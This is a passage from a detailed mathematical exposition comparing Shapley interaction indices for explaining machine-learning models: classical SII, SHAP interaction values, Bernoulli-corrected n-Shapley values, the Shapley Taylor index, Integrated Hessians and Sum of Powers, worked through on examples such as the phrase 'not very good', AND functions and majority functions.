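The footnote gives the result as a = b. That is correct for single entries of the table, but not after the two entries for a pair are combined into one term. If each feature and each combined pair got the same amount, efficiency would make that amount 2/(t(t + 1)). This equal split defines another index that satisfies all four axioms.

Dhamdhere and colleagues left open which additional axiom would lead to their construction. Economists had already studied tables with similar properties. Hausken and Mohr (2001), in *The value of a player in n-person games*, decomposed the Shapley value into a matrix of every player's value to every other player, and applied it to voting in the European Council of Ministers. An entry is positive if one player benefits the other, and each row and column sums to a player's Shapley value. Hausken (2020), in *The Shapley Value of Coalitions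 to Other Coalitions*, extended the matrix to groups by adding up the values of each member of one group to each member of the other. The matrix's row and column sums don't identify a particular index because, as shown above, every index that satisfies the four axioms at order 2 has them once each pair's value is split in half.

The table compares the classical index with the three efficient alternatives for "not very good". The entries are rounded, so some column sums appear to differ from the stated total by 0.01.

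| Term | Classical SII | Corrected SII | Shapley of Shapley | Equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.63 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| very | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| good | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| not, very | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| not, good | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.52 | −0.35 |
| very, good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The last three columns have the same total but divide it quite differently among the terms. Under the corrected SII, the negative output comes almost entirely from the interaction between "not" and "good". With equal amounts, "not" by itself contributes more than that interaction does. The columns also differ in how closely they match the model's score for "very good", which is 0.9. The terms for "very", "good" and their pair sum to 0.88 under the corrected SII, 0.61 under the Shapley value of the Shapley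 value, and 0.52 with equal amounts.

The corrected SII does well here because the three-word interaction is weak. On an AND function of ten features, it gives each feature −0.4 and each pair 1/9. These terms sum to 1 over all ten features, which is correct. But over any five of the features they sum to −0.89, when the correct value is 0.

### SHAP interaction values

The corrected SII of order 2 is best known as SHAP interaction values. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced them for models that combine many decision trees. They had already developed Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values in such models, and wanted to separate each feature's effect from its interactions.

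Their explanation is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair's classical index is split in half between the two entries for that pair:

Φ_{ij} = I_{ij}(v)/2 for i ≠ j

The diagonal contains what Lundberg and colleagues call the main effects, which they obtain by subtraction:

Φ_{ii} = φ_i − Σ_{j ≠ i} Φ_{ij}

Each row of the matrix sums to a Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to v(N) − v(∅). *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) adds one more entry for v(∅), which brings the total to the model's output. The matrix splits each interaction equally between two off-diagonal entries, so the two entries for "not" and "good" would each be −0.525, and a reader has to add them to get the interaction of −1.05.

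Under the recursive axiom, each interaction is a difference between two Shapley values, so Lundberg and colleagues need to run Tree SHAP only twice for each feature j, once with j always present and once with j always absent. Computing time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that sampling methods, which are not specific to trees, would have needed over three years of processor time to get reliable interaction values for its chronic kidney disease dataset, compared with almost two days for Shapley values alone.

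A model of mortality risk from the same work illustrates the use of the matrix. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the Shapley value of that measurement ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6 on the log-risk scale. One cannot tell why from the Shapley values alone. The matrix separates out the interaction between blood pressure and age, which accounts for most of the spread. The model adds more risk for high blood pressure in younger people than in older people.

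The term "main effect" is slightly misleading. Subtracting half of each pair value removes two-feature interactions exactly, because a = 0 when t = 2. For interactions among three or more features, a is negative, so part of the interaction remains in the main effect with the opposite sign. For example, each main effect in an AND function of three features is −1/6, even though adding a feature never lowers the output.

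### Correcting higher orders with Bernoulli numbers

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the correction to any order. They call the result n-Shapley values, where n is the order of explanation rather than the number of features. Fumagalli and colleagues call it n-SII, and later work uses k-SII.

The construction starts with the Shapley values at order 1 and raises the order one step at a time. At step k, every set K of k features gets its classical index I_K. Each smaller non-empty set S then gets a correction for every K that contains it:

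Φ^k_S = Φ^{k−1}_S + B_{k−s} · Σ_{K ⊇ S, |K| = k} I_K

The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin, from B₁, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. At order 2, each feature gets −1/2 times the sum of its pair values, the subtraction that Lundberg and colleagues use.

Bernoulli numbers appear because each step must leave the total unchanged. A set K of k features has C(k, s) subsets of size s, where C(k, s) is the binomial coefficient. Counting K's own term and all the corrections to its subsets, step k adds I_K to the total this many times:

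1 + Σ_{s=1}^{k−1} C(k, s) B_{k−s}

Efficiency requires this sum to be zero. At k = 2 the condition is 1 + 2B₁ = 0, so B₁ = −1/2. At k = 3 it is 1 + 3B₁ + 3B₂ = 0, so B₂ = 1/6. Each further value of k determines one more factor, and these equations are the standard recursive definition of the Bernoulli numbers.

In "not very good", the classical index of the triple is −0.1. Going from order 2 to order 3 changes the value for the pair "not" and "good" from −1.05 to −1.05 + 0.05 = −1.0, and the value for "not" from −0.083 to −0.083 − 0.017 = −0.1. The new values are the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the values always equal these coefficients once the order equals the number of features. As the order increases, the values therefore go from the Shapley values to the Möbius coefficients.

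The corrected values depend on the order, unlike those of the classical index, so someone who goes from pairs to triples has to revise the numbers already reported. Bordt and von Luxburg use this as a diagnostic, since the values change with the order only if the model contains higher-order interactions. They found interactions of very high order in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict income. An explanation of that model at order 2 would still have summed to the right total, but it would not have shown how much of the total came from larger sets.

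### Should an interaction index be efficient?

Machine-learning researchers mostly favor efficiency. Fumagalli and colleagues call it desirable in machine learning, and Tsai and colleagues argue that an index without it no longer distributes the prediction among the interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with efficiency for a similar reason.

The case is weaker in game theory. If players divide the proceeds of a joint venture, their payments must sum to the proceeds. But only individual players receive payments, not pairs. For groups, the classical index measures average synergy instead of a payment. There is no particular reason for these averages to sum to the output when the pairs overlap, just as nobody expects the correlations between several variables to sum to 1.

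Imposing efficiency afterwards can also push a word's main effect outside the range of its marginal contributions. The word "not" changes the output by −0.1, −0.1, −1.1 or −1.2, depending on which other words are present. Its main effect under the corrected SII is −0.083, which is weaker than its effect in any of the four contexts. Unlike the Shapley value, the corrected value is therefore not an average of the word's marginal contributions, and it's hard to say what it measures other than what remains after the subtraction.

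An index can be efficient and also measure average synergy. Fumagalli and colleagues note that, for sets of the largest size k, both the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap are weighted averages of discrete derivatives, with weights that sum to 1. Efficiency conflicts instead with keeping Shapley values for single features, because the interaction terms must then sum to zero.

Anyone who wants to add up the terms or report them as percentages of a prediction needs efficiency. Someone checking whether a sentiment model handles negation needs only the sign and size of one interaction, which the classical index gives. Efficiency alone is a weak reason to choose an index, since the index that gives zero to every pair also satisfies it, so the additional condition matters more. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the interaction distribution axiom, which sets a to zero for every AND function of two or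 more features when k = 2, while Tsai and colleagues use a regression that fits the terms to v on all subsets.

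## The Shapley Taylor interaction index

At order 2, if single features get no share of larger AND functions, efficiency requires the pairs to divide the whole amount, and symmetry makes their shares equal. This gives the Shapley Taylor index (STII), which Dhamdhere and colleagues posted in 2019 and published at ICML in 2020. They define it for every order k by a random process much like the one behind the Shapley value, and prove that it is the only index that satisfies their five axioms.

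### Definition by orderings

Choose an order of explanation k and draw a random ordering of the n features. Each set S of at most k features then gets a number:

- If S has fewer than k features, the number is Δ_S v(∅), the discrete derivative in the empty context.
- If S has exactly k features, the number is Δ_S v(P), where P contains the features that come before every member of S.

The index of S is the average of this number over all n! orderings. The ordering makes no difference for the smaller sets, so their index is their Möbius coefficient a(S).

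In "not very good" with k = 2, the single words get −0.1, 0 and 0.6. For the pair "not" and "good", the context contains "very" in the one third of orderings where "very" comes first, and is empty in the rest. The pair's index is therefore (2/3)(−1.0) + (1/3)(−1.1), or about −1.03.

The classical index gives this pair −1.05, because "very" comes before the fused player in half of the orderings. Under STII the two words have separate positions in the ordering, and "very" is part of the context only if it comes before both of them. Contexts therefore tend to be smaller than under the classical index.

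### The closed form

To turn the average into a formula, we can count the orderings in which the context of S is exactly T. The t features in T fill the first t places, in any of t! arrangements. The next place must go to a member of S, which leaves k choices, because any other feature there would join the context. The remaining n − t − 1 features can follow in any arrangement. So T is the context in k · t!(n − t − 1)! of the n! orderings, and for a set S of size k

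I_S(v) = (k/n) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, t)

Dhamdhere and colleagues reach the same formula by a longer route, through the Möbius coefficients and an integral.

When k = 1, there are no smaller non-empty sets, and the weight of each context is 1/(n · C(n − 1, t)), which equals t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. This is the weight in the Shapley value, so STII of order 1 is the Shapley value. When k = n, the only set of size k is N, and its only context is the empty set, so every term is a Möbius coefficient.

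The formula also gives more total weight to smaller context sizes. For a pair of words in a 20-word sentence, the contexts with t other words have a total weight of (19 − t)/190. The empty context gets 10%, and the context of all 18 other words gets about 0.5%. The classical index gives every size 1/19, or about 5.3%. The weighted average context size is six words under STII and nine under the classical index.

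### The axioms

Four of the five axioms are linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the stronger form of the dummy axiom, in which a feature that adds the same amount in every context gets that amount, and every larger set that contains it gets zero. The axiom of Tsai and colleagues covers only a feature with no effect, and assigns zero to every set that contains it.

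The difference doesn't affect the results, because the narrower axiom implies the broader one when linearity and efficiency hold. If feature i adds c in every context, then v is the sum of c·u_{i} and a function that doesn't depend on i. For the second function, the narrower axiom makes the index zero for every set containing i. In c·u_{i}, no other feature has an effect, so efficiency assigns all of c to i.

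The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, concerns an AND function multiplied by any constant c. In its original form, it requires

I_S(c·u_T) = 0 for every S ⊊ T with s < k

where S ⊊ T means that S is a proper subset of T. Sets of size k are exempt because the explanation has no term for an interaction among more than k features, and efficiency still requires its value to go somewhere.

The distribution axiom can be divided into two parts. The first is a weaker axiom that *Distributing Synergy Functions* calls the baseline test for interactions. It requires that when T has at most k features, T's proper subsets receive none of u_T. At order 2, this rules out both applying the Shapley value twice and splitting the value equally, since each method gives single features part of a two-feature AND function. The corrected SII passes the test but fails the rest of the axiom, which requires that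 AND functions of more than k features go only to subsets of size k. For an AND function of three features, the corrected SII gives each single feature −1/6. *Distributing Synergy Functions* calls an index top-distributing if it sends everything above order k to sets of size k.

### Why the index is unique

Suppose we apply an index that satisfies all five axioms to an AND function u_T. Features outside T have no effect on u_T, so by the dummy axiom only subsets of T can have nonzero values. The next step depends on the size of T.

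If T has fewer than k features, so do its proper subsets, and their indices are zero by the distribution axiom. Only T remains, so its index is 1 by efficiency.

If T has k or more features, the distribution axiom assigns zero to every subset with fewer than k features, which leaves the C(t, k) subsets of size k. Permuting the members of T doesn't change u_T, so these subsets get equal amounts by symmetry. The amounts sum to 1 by efficiency, so each subset gets 1/C(t, k).

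The constant function u_∅ gives zero to every set, since no feature has any effect on it. Linearity then determines the index of every set function:

I_S(v) = a(S) if s < k

I_S(v) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / C(t, k) if s = k

This proves that at most one index satisfies the axioms. The remaining step is to check that the index defined by orderings satisfies them. Linearity holds because discrete derivatives are linear in v, and symmetry holds because the average includes every ordering. For the dummy axiom, Dhamdhere and colleagues note that Δ_S v(T) is the amount by which adding i to T changes Δ_{S∖{i}} v(T). If S has two or more members and i adds the same amount in every context, that change is zero.

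Efficiency and distribution are easiest to check on AND functions. When T has fewer than k features, only the term for T itself is non-zero. When T has k or more features, all terms below order k are zero, because u_T stays at zero until every member of T is present. For a set S of size k, Δ_S u_T(P) is 1 if S lies inside T and all other members of T come before S, and 0 otherwise. In a given ordering, only the set of the last k members of T meets this condition, so that set receives the whole value and efficiency holds even before averaging. Every set of k members of T is equally likely to come last, which again gives each a share of 1/C(t, k).

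At order 2, STII gives each pair in an AND function of three features 1/3, while the classical index gives it 1/2. For ten features, the values are 1/45 and 1/9. A high-order interaction therefore adds less to each pair under STII, but each pair's value still combines interactions of every size from two upwards.

The table gives STII for "not very good" at each order. Rounding makes the first two columns appear to sum to −0.29.

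| Term | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| very | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| good | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| not, very | | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| not, good | | −1.03 | −1.00 |
| very, good | | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| not, very, good | | | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Each term changes at most once as k increases, when k first exceeds the size of the set. After that it equals the set's Möbius coefficient. Going from pairs to triples therefore means revising the pair terms but not the single-word terms, whereas the corrected SII can require changes to both.

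### The Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a function at one point from its derivatives at another. STII is the result of doing this for the multilinear extension g of v, starting at the baseline. Let h(x) = g(x, …, x) be the expected output when every feature is present with probability x. Then h(0) = v(∅) and h(1) = v(N), so h(1) − h(0) is the total that an efficient index distributes. Expanding h around 0 up to order k − 1, with the remainder as an integral, gives

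h(1) − h(0) = Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} h^{(j)}(0)/j! + ∫₀¹ [(1 − x)^{k−1}/(k − 1)!] h^{(k)}(x) dx

where h^{(j)} is the jth derivative. The equation is exact because it includes the remainder.

The next step is to divide each derivative among sets of features. By the chain rule, h^{(j)} is the sum of the partial derivatives of g over all sequences of j variables. Sequences that repeat a variable contribute nothing, because g is linear in each variable separately. A set of j different features appears in j! sequences, all with the same derivative. Therefore

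h^{(j)}(x) = j! Σ_{|S|=j} (∂^j g/∂x_S)(x, …, x)

In the terms below order k, the factor j! cancels, and each set S contributes its partial derivative at (0, …, 0). This is Δ_S v(∅), as in the definition of STII. In the remainder, k!/(k − 1)! = k, so each set S of size k contributes

∫₀¹ k(1 − x)^{k−1} (∂^k g/∂x_S)(x, …, x) dx

This integral also equals the average over orderings. As in the classical index, each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. The context of S consists of the features that arrive before the first member of S. The other k − 1 members arrive after the first, so its arrival time x has density k(1 − x)^{k−1}. Given x, the expected discrete derivative is again the partial derivative of g at (x, …, x).

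For "not very good", h(x) = 0.5x − 0.7x² − 0.1x³. At order 2, the first-order term h′(0) = 0.5 is the sum of the single words' terms, and the remainder, −0.8, is the sum of the three pairs' terms. For "not" and "good", the partial derivative is −1.0 − 0.1x, and its integral with weight 2(1 − x) is −1.03, as before.

The classical index integrates the same partial derivative with equal weight along the diagonal. Under STII, the weight for pairs at order 2 falls from 2 at x = 0 to zero at x = 1, and half of the total weight lies below x = 0.29. For triples at order 3, half lies below x = 0.21. As the order increases, the weight concentrates closer to the baseline. Tsai and colleagues show that the corresponding weight in Faith-Shap for sets of size k is symmetric around x = 1/2, so it favors neither small nor large contexts.

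The context in which all other features are present gets a weight of only 1/C(n, k), although this is the context in the input we want to explain. If two words interact strongly in a full 20-word sentence but not in shorter fragments, STII at order 2 reflects very little of that interaction, because the full context gets 1/190 of the weight.

### The objection to empty contexts

The terms below order k don't average over contexts. At order 2, the term for a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), regardless of how the feature behaves when others are present. Tsai and colleagues call these lower-order terms "impoverished" and contrast them with the Shapley value, which includes a feature's contributions to larger sets. They argue that the problem also affects the terms of order k, which have to account for everything the lower-order terms leave out and can't represent it properly by themselves. In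 their teamwork example, a task needs at least two people, so every individual's term is zero at order 2.

Relying on the empty context also makes the index sensitive to errors on nearly empty inputs. Suppose a sentiment model scores every one-word input too high by ε, perhaps because its training data contained no one-word reviews. At order 2, each single-word term is then too high by ε. The total doesn't change, so each pair term is too low by 2ε/(n − 1), which is about 0.1ε for 20 words. The Shapley values don't change, because the error raises each word's contribution to the empty context and lowers its contribution to one-word contexts by the same amount, and the Shapley value weights both context sizes equally.

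Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the distribution axiom to prevent single features from accumulating higher-order interactions. A term for a set smaller than k then measures only that set's own interaction. They accept that the terms of order k are reductive, since these also include larger interactions. But they point out that the Shapley value has the same property, because it distributes all interactions among single features. Increasing k reduces the problem but requires more computation and a longer explanation.

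Their reply explains the choice but does not remove the objection, because a term can exclude all higher-order effects only if it ignores how the features in S behave when other features are present. The discrete derivative Δ_S v(T) is the sum of a(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T, so an average that gives positive weight to any non-empty T also includes coefficients of larger sets.

Which property matters more depends on what the user wants to know. The term for "good" at order 2 is 0.6, which correctly describes what the word does alone but not what it adds to a typical phrase. The term's usefulness also depends on the baseline. An empty review is a possible input, but a house with every feature at its average value may be unlike any real house. *Distributing Synergy Functions* recommends top-distributing methods for finding strong interactions of one particular size k, and other methods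 for emphasizing interactions of all sizes up to k.

### Continuous inputs and Integrated Hessians

A set function records the model's output only when each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. For a continuous feature such as floor area, it leaves out the output at values in between. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested using the Taylor series to define interactions directly for continuous functions, for example by integrating the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives. They left open whether some equivalent of the distribution axiom would make such a method unique. They also left open how well it would work when the Hessian is not well defined, as in networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and so have a kink at zero.

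Their suggestion would generalize Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. This method is a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and integrates each partial derivative of the model f:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), and they can distinguish features that a set function treats as equal. In an example from *Distributing Synergy Functions*, the model is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the input is (2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is zero unless both features are present, so the Shapley value gives each half. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂.

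Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended this method to pairs by applying it to itself. The attribution φ_i is a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can divide it among the features in turn. The part of φ_i that goes to feature j is, for i ≠ j,

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ (∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

This method is called Integrated Hessians. The diagonal entry Γ_ii, the main effect of feature i, is a similar integral plus a term with the first derivative. Row i of the matrix sums to φ_i, and the whole matrix sums to f(x) − f(x′). As in the matrix of SHAP interaction values, each pair of features has two equal entries, Γ_ij and Γ_ji.

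Janizek and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a network trained on the XOR function, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is the same as at the baseline, where both are off. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero in either case. With both features on, Integrated Hessians assigns a main effect of 5.48 to each feature and −5.48 to each off-diagonal entry. Unlike the Integrated Gradients attributions, these values show that each feature raises the output but their interaction cancels the increase.

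Integrated Hessians is not a continuous version of STII, even though it uses second derivatives. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Integrated Gradients attribution φ₁ is x₁x₂/2, and applying Integrated Gradients to φ₁ gives 1/4. All four entries of the matrix are 1/4, so each feature gets 1/4 and the pair gets 1/2, whereas STII gives the whole value to the pair. *Distributing Synergy Functions* notes that Integrated Hessians therefore fails the baseline test for interactions.

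For a product of t different variables, Integrated Hessians gives 1/t² to each feature and 2/t² to each pair. Applying the Shapley value twice gives the same shares, so applying Integrated Hessians to the multilinear extension of v reproduces that index exactly. Integrated Hessians and STII also weight the path differently. Substituting u = αβ turns the double integral in Integrated Hessians into a single integral with weight −u ln u, which is zero at both the baseline and the input and largest at u ≈ 0.37. STII gives the most weight to the baseline.

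To handle ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as its parameter β increases. Without the replacement, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the method would find no interactions. They make the replacement only when computing the explanation, so the network needs no retraining. A large β keeps the smoothed network close to the original, but for a one-layer network, their upper bound on the number of points needed to approximate the integral grows with β². In practice, they found that fewer than 300 points were enough, and often about 50.

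They also compared the method with the classical index and STII on simulated data. The target was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features, and they trained a network whose predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with it. They then removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. Integrated Hessians did about as well as the two Shapley indices on all five types of interaction they tried, and better than the other methods. It was also much faster. They estimated that a sampling version of the classical index would have needed about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features.

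This test can't show which of the three methods divides the output best. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the classical index and STII agree on the value of every pair when a function has no interactions of three or more features. The test also depends only on how each method ranks the interactions. When the interactions are products, Integrated Hessians gives each pair half of its interaction, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

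*Distributing Synergy Functions* defines a pure interaction among the features in T as a function that depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Replacing AND functions with these pure interactions leaves the wording of the distribution axiom almost unchanged. But symmetry no longer forces equal shares. In x₁²x₂x₃, for example, the three pairs of variables can get different amounts because only x₁ is squared.

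The paper therefore adds a continuity condition, which requires the interactions of a function's Taylor polynomials to converge to those of the function. Under linearity and this condition, a rule for dividing products of powers among sets of features determines the method for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series). The paper's top-distributing rule, Sum of Powers, gives each set of k features in a product a share proportional to the sum of their exponents. For x₁²x₂x₃ at order 2, with the baseline at zero, the two pairs that contain x₁ get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4. When all exponents in a product of t features are 1, each set gets 1/C(t, k), as in STII.

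Sum of Powers is thus a continuous version of STII, but it is unique only if we accept its rule for dividing products of powers. The distribution axiom determines which sets share a product but not how much each set receives, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* acknowledges that other weightings might be preferable.

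## Simple functions on which the classical index misleads

Dhamdhere and colleagues support their choice of axioms with three small test functions. They find that STII gives the answer they expect for each one, while the classical index exaggerates the interactions or gives them odd signs. All three functions can be checked by hand. Most of the reported values are correct, but one printed formula is wrong, and the third function is as much a problem for STII as for the classical index.

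### A linear model with one cross term

The first function is a linear model of three features with one product added:

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃

The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each feature, 0 for each pair and c for the triple, and v(N) is 3 + c. An explanation of order 2 has no term for the triple, so an efficient index must include c in the values for features or pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect a value of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair.

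STII gives these values. The classical index gives each pair c/2, because the pair's discrete derivative is 0 without the third feature and c with it, and the index weights the two cases equally. The three pairs then sum to 3c/2, which is 1.5 times what the product adds to the output.

For single features, Dhamdhere and colleagues use the main effects of the corrected SII, which subtract half of each pair value from the Shapley value. The Shapley value of each feature is 1 + c/3, and each feature belongs to two pairs, so the main effect is

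1 + c/3 − ½(c/2 + c/2) = 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6

Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3 instead, both in the preprint and in the version published at ICML. The printed figure is wrong. By their own account, the main effects and pair values together satisfy efficiency, so they must sum to 3 + c. With 1 − c/6 they do:

3(1 − c/6) + 3c/2 = 3 + c

With 1 − c/3 the sum is only 3 + c/2. The table gives the correct values.

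| Term | Möbius coefficient | STII, k = 2 | Classical SII | Corrected SII, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 1 | 1 | 1 + c/3 | 1 − c/6 |
| Each pair | 0 | c/3 | c/2 | c/2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 + c | 3 + 5c/2 | 3 + c |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the main effect turns negative once c exceeds 3. With the mistake corrected, this happens only when c exceeds 6, so their argument works only in that range. At c = 4, for example, their formula gives −1/3, but the correct value is +1/3.

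The objection holds for larger c. At c = 12, each feature has a main effect of −1 and each pair has a value of 6. But adding a feature raises the output by 1 in three of its four contexts and by 13 in the fourth, so reading the main effect as the feature's own contribution would give the wrong sign.

However, the expected answer assumes the interaction distribution axiom, which requires a value of 1 for each feature. The value of c/3 for each pair then follows from efficiency and symmetry. The example therefore illustrates the axiom but isn't independent evidence for it. STII also assigns c/3 to pairs whose coefficient is zero, so a reader who took its pair terms for coefficients would wrongly conclude that the model contains products of two features.

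At order 3, the triple has its own term, and STII returns the coefficients 1, 0 and c. The classical index still gives each pair c/2, because its values don't depend on the order. That looks like double counting, but Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* that a measure of the interaction between the first two features in c·x₁x₂x₃ should grow with c, because the two interact more strongly as c grows. STII gives that pair zero at order 3 for every c.

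Patel and colleagues make this requirement an axiom called monotonicity. The index of S must be larger for one function than for another whenever the discrete derivative of S is at least as large in every context and larger in at least one. The classical index satisfies the axiom because it gives every context a positive weight. STII satisfies it only for sets of size k, because its terms for smaller sets depend only on the empty context.

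Patel and colleagues also tried the axiom on a three-level decision tree that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They changed the output of one leaf from 0.67 to 0.01, so the tree no longer predicted high income for a married, well-educated person without a large capital gain. The effects of marital status and capital gain now depended more on each other, and the classical index for the pair rose. A simpler measure, which resets both features to their baseline values and records the change in output, stayed the same.

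The two sides disagree about what a pair's index should measure. If it should be the coefficient of x₁x₂, it should be zero for this function whatever the value of c. But it should not be zero if it is meant to describe how much the two features depend on each other across contexts.

### Products of many features

The second function is the product of all n features, or their logical AND. Its pairwise interaction values sum to n/2 under the classical index but to 1 under STII, which is the function's value when all features are present.

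Dhamdhere and colleagues stress that the inflation factor, n/2, depends on the size of the product. A model usually contains interactions of several sizes, each with its own factor, so a user cannot correct the pair values by dividing them all by the same number.

Consider a function of 12 features that combines a short product with a long one:

v = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄···x₁₂

With all features present, each product adds 1 to the output. The classical index gives the pair in the short product a value of 1 and each of the 45 pairs in the long product a value of 1/9, for a total of 5 in the long product. By these totals, the long product would account for five sixths of the interaction in the model. Under the Shapley Taylor index, the pair values in each product total 1.

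Each value of 1/9 is correct as an average, and the problem arises only in the sum. For each of the 45 pairs, the discrete derivative is nonzero only when the other eight features in the product are present, and it comes from the same jump from 0 to 1. The sum therefore counts that jump once for every pair.

The example therefore rules out using the classical index to compare the totals for different groups of features, but it does not rule out using the index for a single pair.

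### The majority function

The third function is 1 when at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, the output is 1 when at least two are present. The classical index gives zero to every pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider unexpected because the output depends entirely on features occurring together. For three features, the index of the triple is −2, which they call "a non-intuitive number".

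With three features, adding both members of a pair to the empty context changes the output from 0 to 1, while adding only one does nothing, so the discrete derivative is 1. When the third feature is present, adding either member changes the output from 0 to 1 and adding the other has no further effect, so the discrete derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each context has a weight of one half, so the average is zero.

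Dhamdhere and colleagues then sum the classical index over feature sets of every size. They find that the sum diverges and alternates in sign as n grows, although the output with all features present is always 1. Tsai and colleagues cite this divergence as a reason to require efficiency. The formula for the index gives these values for small n.

| Number of features | Each pair | The full set | Sum over all non-empty sets |
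|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| 7 | 0 | −20 | −33 |

The sum does grow in size, and its sign changes with every second feature. For a fixed number of features, the values of sets with two or more members do not always have the same sign, although Dhamdhere and colleagues say they do. With four features, each triple has a value of −1/2, while the full set has a value of 3.

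They see no intuitive reason for the changing signs, but the coefficients of the function supply one. For three features, the majority function is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

When all three features are present, the pairs contribute 3 and the output is 1, so the last term must contribute −2. This is the Möbius coefficient of the triple, and STII gives the triple the same value at order 3.

With seven features, the coefficients are 1 for each set of four, −4 for each set of five, 10 for each set of six and −20 for the full set. The coefficients at each size correct the overcounting left by the previous size. STII returns these coefficients at order 7, so its terms also grow and change sign. But they add up to 1 (35 − 84 + 70 − 20), while the values of the classical index add up to −33.

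We can stop at pairs with the classical index, although Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that it requires a user to compare 2^n numbers, whereas the pairwise version of STII gives some insight with only about n². At order 2, the classical index gives each feature 1/n and each pair zero, and these values sum to 1. The divergence appears only when we add the values for larger sets. This does not explain why the pairs get zero.

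### Why the pair values cancel

The output of the majority function depends only on how many features are present. For any function of this kind, we can write v(m) for the output with m features. The discrete derivative of a pair in a context of t features is then

[v(t + 2) − v(t + 1)] − [v(t + 1) − v(t)]

This is the difference between two successive increments of v. The classical index gives every context size from 0 to n − 2 the same weight, 1/(n − 1), so the increments in the middle cancel when we add the terms. Only the last increment and the first one are left:

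I_{ij}(v) = { [v(n) − v(n − 1)] − [v(1) − v(0)] } / (n − 1)

The value for a pair therefore depends only on how much the first and last features each add. In the majority function with more than two features, neither the first nor the last feature changes the output, so the value is zero.

When the context is two features short of a majority, both members of the pair are needed to complete it, so the discrete derivative is 1. When the context is one feature short, either member can complete the majority and the other is redundant, so the derivative is −1. In all other contexts the derivative is zero. The synergy in the first case and the redundancy in the second carry equal weight, so they cancel.

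The threshold does not have to be one half. Patel and colleagues note that pairs get zero for functions that require at least m features, although their statement leaves out the extreme cases. By the identity above, the pair value is zero for every m from 2 to n − 1, 1/(n − 1) when all n features are necessary, and −1/(n − 1) when one feature is enough.

The identity also shows that the classical index of order 2 can't distinguish the majority function from one with no interactions, which is a more serious problem than the zero by itself. Suppose the output is the fraction of features present, v(m) = m/n. This function is additive, so it contains no interactions. The index gives each feature 1/n and each pair zero, exactly as it does for the majority function.

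Two games with 11 players from Tsai and colleagues show how much the first increment can matter. One is the teamwork example, where a task needs at least two people. Each person then adds 1 to the payoff, but every pair on the team costs p because its members may not cooperate:

v(m) = m − p·m(m − 1)/2 for m ≥ 2, and v(0) = v(1) = 0

With p = 0.1, the payoff is 5.5 for both ten and eleven people, so the eleventh person adds nothing. The first person also adds nothing, so the classical index of a pair is zero. With p = 0.2, the eleventh person lowers the payoff by 1, and the index is −1/10. Tsai and colleagues expect a value close to −p in both cases.

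For p = 0.1, the discrete derivative is +1.9 in the empty context, where two people can start the task together but neither can alone. It is negative in the other 511 contexts. The empty context has a tenth of the total weight because it is the only one of its size, and this is enough for its positive value to cancel all the negative ones.

In the second game, a family earns 3 units for each wind turbine its members run. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), except that a single member can use a turbine the family already owns for free. From two members upwards, each additional member adds more than the one before, so Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction, but the classical index gives −0.12. The discrete derivative is positive in 511 of the 512 contexts, but it is about −4.2 in the empty context because the family loses the free turbine when a second member joins.

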